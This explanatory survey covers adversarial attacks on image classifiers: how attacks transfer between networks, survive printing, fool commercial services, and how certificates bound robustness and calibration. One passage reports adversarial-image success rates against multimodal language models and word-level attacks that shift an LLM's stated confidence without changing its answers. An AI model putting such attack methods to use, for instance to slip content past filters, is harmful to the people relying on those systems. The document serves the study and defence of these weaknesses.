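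### Stronger attacks that transfer less

Kurakin and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, with the budget fixed at 16 brightness levels. They used each of four Inception networks to make 1,000 images, then tested those images on the other three. The table gives the range over all pairs.

| Attack | Transfer among images that fooled the attacked network | Error rate of the other network on all attacked images |
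|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM, untargeted | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack targeting the least likely class fooled its own network at least 99% of the time but transferred least well to other networks. Even the 27% to 35% in the last column overstates its effect, because these networks misclassify roughly a fifth of unaltered images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of one network's parameters that other networks do not share.

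FGSM had a higher transfer rate than untargeted BIM between two copies of Inception v3, but the second copy's error rates on all attacked images were almost equal. Of the images that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second with FGSM and 46% with BIM. The error rates on all attacked images were 52% and 51%, because BIM fooled the first copy more often. FGSM is therefore the better choice for an attacker who submits only images that have already fooled their own network, but it offers little advantage to one who submits every image.

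The budget had a clearer effect. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled it from 8 levels to 16, the number of images that fooled the attacked network rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second network rose by more than 20%.

### Changing only the number of steps

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured how BIM's success changes with the number of steps, which comparing FGSM with BIM does not show. They attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16 levels, divided equally among 1 to 10 steps. With one step, BIM is the same as FGSM. As the number of steps grew, BIM's success on the other networks gradually fell.

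One momentum method keeps a running total of the gradients from all steps so far and moves each pixel according to the sign of that total. It rescales each gradient before adding it so that no single step dominates the total.

If one pixel's rescaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, +2 and −1, BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to its original value. The momentum method follows the running totals, which are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it moves the pixel up four times. Momentum smooths out brief reversals, which may reflect peculiarities of the attacked network, and uses more of the perturbation budget.

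The next table gives success rates after ten steps on 1,000 images that all the networks had originally classified correctly.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum method | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

BIM and the momentum method were equally successful on the attacked network, but the momentum method's success rate on each of the other networks was more than double BIM's. The same momentum images succeeded only 8% to 15% of the time against three networks trained to resist transferred attacks.

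BIM sometimes transferred better than FGSM. Dong and colleagues also made images on the other three ordinary networks, giving twelve pairs in all, and BIM did worse in ten and better in two. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that attacks with several steps transferred better than one-step attacks in most cases. It attributes poor transfer to small irregularities in the attacked network's loss, which an attacker can smooth out by averaging gradients over nearby images. Later work has still tended to agree with Kurakin and colleagues, and *Looking From the Future* (2024) describes plain BIM as very poor at transfer.

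### Does the budget explain the disagreement?

The experiments agree better once one separates the number of steps from the size of the change.

| Experiment | Limit on the change | What increased | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, MNIST | No fixed limit | κ | Rose to nearly 100% |
| Ozbulak and colleagues, ImageNet | None | Steps | Rose |
| Dong and colleagues, BIM | 16 levels | Steps | Fell |
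| Dong and colleagues, momentum | 16 levels | Steps | Stayed high |
| Dong and colleagues, BIM | 1 to 40 levels | Steps and budget | Rose |

The two BIM experiments are the most informative because they use the same method and the same attacked network. In one, Dong and colleagues held the budget fixed, and transfer fell with more steps. In the other, they kept each step at one level and raised the budget with the number of steps, and transfer to ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly. BIM's success rate on the attacked network soon reached 100%, so it could not be used to predict the later gains in transfer.

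The budget therefore explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Under the same fixed budget, transfer fell with BIM and held up with momentum, so the direction of the steps must also matter. However, this comparison does not fully control for size, because Dong and colleagues point out that steadier steps give the perturbation a larger $L_2$ norm, which may itself help transfer. A cleaner test would match the two perturbations in $L_2$ norm as well as in largest change per pixel.

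Extra attack steps can do little by themselves to fool networks other than the one attacked. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalises the size of the perturbation, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 networks. The attacked networks' accuracy fell to between 2% and 7%, but other networks still classified 84% to 92% of the altered images correctly, compared with about 95% of unaltered ones.

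Huang and colleagues then used these images to guide a different attack, which enlarges the change in one of the network's inner layers instead of in its output. The attack reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 34% and 64%. It may also change the pixels more, because it replaces the penalty on the size of the change with a fixed limit.

### Attacking several networks at once

An image that fools several different networks is more likely to exploit something they share. Dong and colleagues attacked three of their four ordinary networks together and tested the resulting images on the fourth. Depending on which network they left out, the momentum method succeeded 70% to 88% of the time and BIM succeeded 44% to 72% of the time. Both methods fooled the attacked group in more than 99% of cases, so success there was again a poor guide to success on the network left out.

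Averaging the networks' logits gave better transfer than averaging their probabilities. With Inception v3 left out, the momentum method succeeded 87.9% of the time with averaged logits and 83.3% with averaged probabilities. Saturation may contribute to this difference, since a network's probability for the wrong class barely changes once it is near 1, even if that class's lead in logits keeps growing.

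Attacking a larger group of networks also improved results on networks trained to resist transferred attacks. When six networks were attacked together and the images were tested on a defended network left out of the group, the success rate rose to between 23% and 40%. In a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS, the organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, with budgets of 4 to 16 levels. Dong and colleagues won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests.

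All of these transfer figures measure whether the second network gave a wrong label, not how confident it was. They do not show whether, when one network misclassifies an image with 99% confidence, another network would also misclassify it with 99% confidence.

### Printed and photographed images

Printing and photographing an image changes it in ways that ordinary attacks aren't designed to handle. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed unaltered and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the cropped photos through the network they had attacked. They held the phone by hand, roughly straight in front of the page, under normal indoor lighting.

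One experiment compared 102 randomly chosen images with 102 chosen because the attack had already produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. For the second group, the correct class also had to be missing from the network's five most probable answers. The table shows how many successful attacks still produced a wrong label after the images were printed and photographed.

| Budget (levels) | FGSM, random | FGSM, confident | BIM, random | BIM, confident | Least likely class, random | Least likely class, confident |
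|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% | 94.9% | 59.6% | 40.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 85.4% | 47.9% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 22.5% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 50.5% | 28.3% | 19.2% | 17.9% | 6.9% |

One-step changes survived better than iterative ones at every budget. At all four budgets, selecting for high confidence improved survival for FGSM, the one-step attack, but reduced it for both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which the printer and camera destroy.

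The individual percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. At 16 levels, for example, the random FGSM figure is based on only about 50 images, since only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it qualify. The consistent direction of the differences across budgets is stronger evidence than any single difference.

Photographing an image can also cause an error without any attack. In the groups selected for confidence, the network misclassified between 4% and 23% of the photographs of unaltered images. For the least-likely-class attack at 2 levels, it correctly classified 93.1% of the photographs of attacked images and 92.2% of those of unaltered images, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect.

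To find out which image changes correct the errors, Kurakin and colleagues digitally applied several of them to 1,000 images attacked with a budget of 16 levels. Changes in brightness and contrast corrected fewer than 5% of the errors caused by FGSM and untargeted BIM, and fewer than 20% of those caused by the least-likely-class attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression corrected up to 80–90% of the errors caused by iterative attacks.

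The results also depend on the equipment and the viewing conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the original test covered only small variations in lighting, distance and angle. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and the same budgets of 2 to 16 levels. This time, printing removed the effect of both plain FGSM and plain PGD, so the network classified the photographed images correctly.

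Versions of the two attacks that accounted for printing and photography did much better, often reducing the network's accuracy on the photographs to zero. But the images they produced were poor at fooling the network as digital files. An attacker who judged them by the network's confidence in the digital files might have discarded images that would have worked when printed and photographed.

### Commercial image classifiers

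Kurakin and colleagues also showed several printed images to a phone app that used a different network from the one they had attacked. The app's labels changed from correct to wrong. They presented this as a demonstration and did not measure a success rate.

In an early trial on a commercial service, published in 2017, Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen and colleagues altered images to fool several of their own networks at once. They then submitted the images to Clarifai, an online image classifier whose network, training data and full list of labels they did not know. Some of the images made the service return unrelated labels.

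In 2018, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and colleagues published a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision that used the service's answers to repeated queries instead of transfer from another model. The service returned scores for only some labels, and the number of labels varied. The researchers said the scores appeared to be neither probabilities nor logits. A high score for a wrong label on such a service is evidence that an attack can affect the number users see, but it is not directly comparable with a softmax probability of the same size.

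*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested several major cloud services and found that some common advice from laboratory experiments did not hold. Images made on simpler networks did not necessarily transfer better, and no single network design was the best source. The study also concluded that similarity between models is not well defined, which makes it hard for an attacker to choose a suitable network in advance.

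### Models that answer in words

Many commercial systems now describe an image in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. According to its full title, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) achieved a success rate above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of its comparisons, the rates were 85% for GPT-4o, 76% for Gemini 2.0 and 17% for Claude 3.5. Newer models have replaced these systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the same images would work on current ones.

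The success rate on such systems depends on how closely a free-form description must match the attacker's target. In the same comparison, 70% of GPT-4o's answers matched the target's keywords under the loosest criterion, 43% under a stricter one and 14% under the strictest. A reported success may therefore be anything from a partly wrong description to one that closely matches the target.

None of these measures uses confidence. A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it produces, but this is not the probability that an image shows a particular object. The same description can be worded in many ways, so any one wording may have a low probability even if the model would almost always name the same object.

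### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask a language model how confident it is. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested this stated confidence with text questions, not images. The models chose an answer and gave their confidence as a percentage. The attacks made small changes to the wording, such as typing errors or synonyms, and kept those that lowered the stated confidence.

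One attack replaced, swapped or removed words. It lowered stated confidence by an average of 7.6 percentage points across two models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. It also changed 42% of the answers that were originally right and 74% of those that were wrong. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because removing or swapping words can alter a question's meaning.

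Stated confidence often did not fall when the answer changed. In one test with GPT-3.5, the attack changed 21.6% of the previously right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, while average confidence went from 94.1% to 93.4%. The attack lowered confidence on only 9% of the questions, so at least 12% of all questions got a different answer with no drop in stated confidence.

This separation between answer and confidence cannot occur in the same way with softmax, because if an attack lowers the top class's probability far enough, another class overtakes it and the label changes. A model that writes "A, 80%" produces the answer and the percentage as separate pieces of text, so either can change without the other. Obadinma and Zhu also found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

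The attacks were designed to lower confidence, so they do not show how easily someone could make a model state high confidence in a chosen wrong answer. They also do not show whether an imperceptible change to an image would have a similar effect on a model that describes pictures.

### Use outside research

The attacks described here come from experiments, demonstrations and a competition. They show what is possible under test conditions, but not how often people use altered images for fraud or to evade content filters.

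Such attacks could happen without being publicly reported. If an altered picture passes a filter with a confident label, the operator has little reason to look at it again. Even someone who notices the wrong label may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake without the original image, and a company that identifies an attack may choose not to disclose the attack.

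## Formal guarantees on confidence

An attack can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because a stronger attack might succeed where it failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can cause a particular failure, regardless of how many iterations an attack uses.

*LiST* (2026), a paper on training robust and calibrated networks, explains that proofs give a lower bound on true robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound. If a proof covers 60% of images and the best known attack leaves 72% correctly classified, the true figure lies between the two. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier sound if it never certifies an image whose label can change within the perturbation budget, and vacuous if it certifies no images, so a vacuous certifier is also sound.

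A certificate can cover the predicted label, the confidence on one image, or the calibration over a dataset. With two classes, confidence can fall from 99% to 51% even when the label is guaranteed not to change. Limits on the confidence for each image don't by themselves show how well confidence matches accuracy across a dataset.

### The margin rule

Suppose the top class leads its strongest rival by γ logits, and a change to the image moves each logit $k$ by $\Delta_k$. The label can flip only if some rival $j$ gains at least γ on the top class. Kalita and Singh derive from this that a flip requires

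$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\text{top}} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\text{top}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

The last two steps become equalities when the rival class's logit rises and the top class's logit falls by the same amount, and the other logits do not change.

To apply the rule to every possible attack, one needs a limit on how far the logits can move. A network has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing the image by an $L_2$ distance $r$ never moves the logits by more than $Lr$. No change smaller than

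$$R = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can then flip the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed around this rule, points out that a large lead is no evidence of robustness unless $L$ is known and small. Two invented two-class networks show why:

| Network | Logit lead | $L$ | Confidence | Certified $L_2$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 95.3% | 0.21 |
| B | 30 | 1,000 | over 99.999999% | 0.02 |

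Network B is far more confident than network A, but its certificate covers changes only a tenth as large. With pixel values from 0 to 1, network A's radius corresponds to about one brightness level per colour value on a CIFAR-10 image. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would raise its confidence but not change the radius, because the lead and $L$ would both grow tenfold.

The rule also limits how far an attack can reduce confidence. If an attacker changes network A's image by 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 10 \times 0.1 = 1.41$, to 1.59, so confidence stays above 83%. With ten classes, a lead of 1.59 guarantees only 35%, because all nine other classes might be just 1.59 behind.

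Computing the Lipschitz constant $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. *LiST* explains that one can instead get an upper bound on $L$ by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, but this product can be much too large. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is over a million even if $L$ is far smaller, and the resulting certificates are nearly useless.

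Researchers therefore build networks whose layers can't amplify differences between inputs, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. Such a network still has to learn to score the top class well above the runner-up. Otherwise, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, its certificates are correct but have radii close to zero.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes another method, which works with almost any network because it needs no Lipschitz constant for the network itself. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the network, and outputs the most common label. A slight change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change each label's share of the copies by only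 a limited amount.

If the top class has at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is 1.645. With σ = 0.25, a 95% share gives a radius of 0.41 and a 99% share gives 0.58. The guarantee applies to the vote. The original network, used alone on the same image, may still be easy to fool.

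The procedure estimates the share $p$ from samples because nobody can compute it exactly. It uses a small sample to identify the likely winner and a larger one to calculate a lower limit for $p$ that holds with, say, 99.9% probability. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, that limit is about 99.993%, which caps the radius at 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level gives a larger $L_2$ distance, 1.52. More noise extends the radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

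*LipNeXt*, which promotes a competing method, objects that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per image and can certify a vulnerable image by mistake. The error rate is typically below 0.1%, but *LipNeXt* considers even that too high for security-critical uses. Smoothing also assumes that the noise is truly random, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on the random number generator.

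### Limits on the confidence in one image

Ordinary smoothing counts a vote cast with 51% confidence the same as one cast with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead. If a class has an average probability $h$ on the original image, its average $h'$ on any image within $R$ satisfies

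$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(h)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le h' \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(h)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

For an average confidence of 90%, and leaving out sampling error, the formula gives these ranges for the same class:

| $L_2$ change | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81% to 95% | 86% to 93% |
| 0.25 | 61% to 99% | 78% to 96% |
| 0.50 | 24% to 99.9% | 61% to 99% |

The formula also limits how far an attack can raise the average probability of a wrong class. If it starts at 2% and σ is 0.25, no attack within an $L_2$ distance of 0.1 can raise it above 4.9%, however many steps the attack takes. The steep climb described in the theory section therefore cannot happen within that distance.

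These ranges are often wider than necessary because they use only the average. Suppose the classifier gives the top class a probability of exactly 55% on every noisy copy. The formula must also hold if the classifier gives that class 100% on 55% of the copies and zero on the rest, since the average is the same. It therefore guarantees an average above 50% only within a radius of 0.03, although no change to the image could move the average if the probability were 55% everywhere. Kumar and colleagues derive a tighter limit from the full distribution of scores, which certified noticeably more images at a given radius in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

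Kumar and colleagues also compared each image's certified radius with the network's confidence and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a large radius but low confidence, and some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence but a small radius. A user therefore can't tell from a high confidence score how much an image could be altered without changing its label. They acknowledge that certifying a score also doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated.

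### Limits on calibration

As the section on warning signs described, an attack can ruin a model's calibration without changing any of its predicted labels. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with changes of up to 2 brightness levels, stopping each attack before the label changed. Lowering the probability of the correct class in this way raised the model's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%.

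An adversarially trained ResNet-50 started with an error of 9.0%, which the most damaging of the four attacks raised to 13.5%. Raising the network's confidence in whatever label it had chosen lowered the error to 0.9%. This suggests that the network had been underconfident, like many of the defended networks discussed earlier.

Emde and colleagues combine certificates for the labels with ranges for the confidence scores to bound the damage an attack can do. For example, if ten images each have a smoothed confidence of 90% and nine are correctly labelled, confidence matches accuracy exactly. With σ = 0.25 and changes of up to 0.25, no label can flip, but each score can range from 61% to 99%. In the worst case, the scores for the nine correct answers drop to 61% and the score for the wrong one rises to 99%. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the calibration error rises from zero to 45%.

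The same worst case gives an exact limit on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). In the example, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.23. Calibration error is harder to limit, because a change in confidence can move an image into a different confidence group, which changes which errors cancel out. Emde and colleagues search for the worst arrangement numerically and describe the result as approximate, because the search may miss it.

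On CIFAR-10, they compare standard adversarial training for smoothed networks with a version that also trains on images altered to worsen calibration. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network provably labels correctly at that radius.

| $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error found, standard | Worst calibration error found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
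| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The extra training helps mainly at the larger radii, where the error remains very high. On ImageNet it made a difference of only 1 to 2%. The calibration figures also leave out images whose labels the method could not certify, so at larger radii they cover a smaller and probably easier group.

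### An approximate certificate for medical images

Smoothing is slow, and Lipschitz networks require special training. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a quicker calculation for networks that are already trained. They group predictions into bins by confidence and limit each bin's calibration error under attack by

$$\text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L_k R.$$

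The middle term accounts for sampling error with $m$ images, with α = 0.05. $L_k$ is the largest estimate among the bin's images of how fast confidence changes with the input. For a bin with a measured error of 0.05, 200 images, an $L_k$ of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, the limit is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the limit on 11 medical image tasks at an $L_2$ radius of 0.1, using random noise and four gradient attacks. For vision transformers, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled those used to compute it. On three tasks where they did not, it often held in about 60% of bins or more, and at best in 93%. ResNet-18 did worse on those three tasks, where the limit held in 57% of bins under random noise and 23% under PGD.

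This limit is unproven, and it fails partly because it estimates $L$ from the gradient at a single point. Saturation makes that estimate especially unreliable. Suppose a two-class network has a logit lead of 6, or 99.8% confidence, and an attack within the radius can reduce the lead to zero. Confidence would fall by almost 50 percentage points, but the gradient at a lead of 6 predicts a fall of about 1.5 points because the slope of softmax is so small there. Taking the largest estimate in each bin helps only if the bin contains an image with a much steeper gradient.

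The formula also has no term for labels that change under attack. Its middle term covers sampling error, but an attack can lower accuracy by any amount. The high success rate on familiar images is partly due to loose limits. For the two smaller transformers, the limit differed from the measured error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step and note that it gives no guarantee about accuracy.

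### A rule for mild changes

Kalita and Singh use the margin rule for a weaker guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant and covers the six mild changes from their consistency tests, such as slight blur or JPEG compression. They apply all six to 1,000 unlabelled images and record √2 times the largest movement of each image's logits. To allow a 5% risk, they set the threshold at the 951st smallest of these values. They certify a new image if its logit lead exceeds the threshold.

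A certified image can flip only if its own value also exceeds the threshold. For a new image drawn in the same way as the first 1,000, the chance of that is at most 5%. The technique is known as conformal prediction, and it works without any assumption about the network. Kalita and Singh tested it in 84 runs:

| Allowed risk | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, others |
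|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The allowed risk is a share of all images, not just the certified ones. With 23.2% of images certified, a 5% risk would allow about a fifth of those to flip, although hardly any did. The share certified also varied widely, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of small photographs.

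An attacker's images are not drawn in the same way as the first 1,000, so the guarantee does not cover them. Limiting the size of the change does not restore the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the 10% increase in brightness moved the input by an average $L_2$ distance of 19.1 but flipped only 2.8% of labels. An attack limited to 2 levels could move such an image by at most 3.0, yet attacks of that size flip far more labels because the attacker chooses the direction. PGD also tends to produce a very large logit lead, so many of its images would probably exceed the threshold and receive a certificate for the wrong label.

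### Certified but wrong

Certificates that cover every change within a radius are more useful against an attacker. If an incoming image has a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's budget, the classifier must give it the same label as the original. An attacker who exceeds that radius may obtain a certificate for a wrong label. In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein published an attack designed to produce such spoofed certificates.

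No certificate of stability can rule out that the model's label for the original image is wrong. Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans in four classes. A ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly but kept its label under 91.3% of the mild changes, although one of the six, a two-degree rotation, had no effect on these very small images. The model recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

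One cause was that drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans, so the networks had learned to predict it rarely. Adjusting the logits for this difference in class frequency raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%, on average across the networks tested, and closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.
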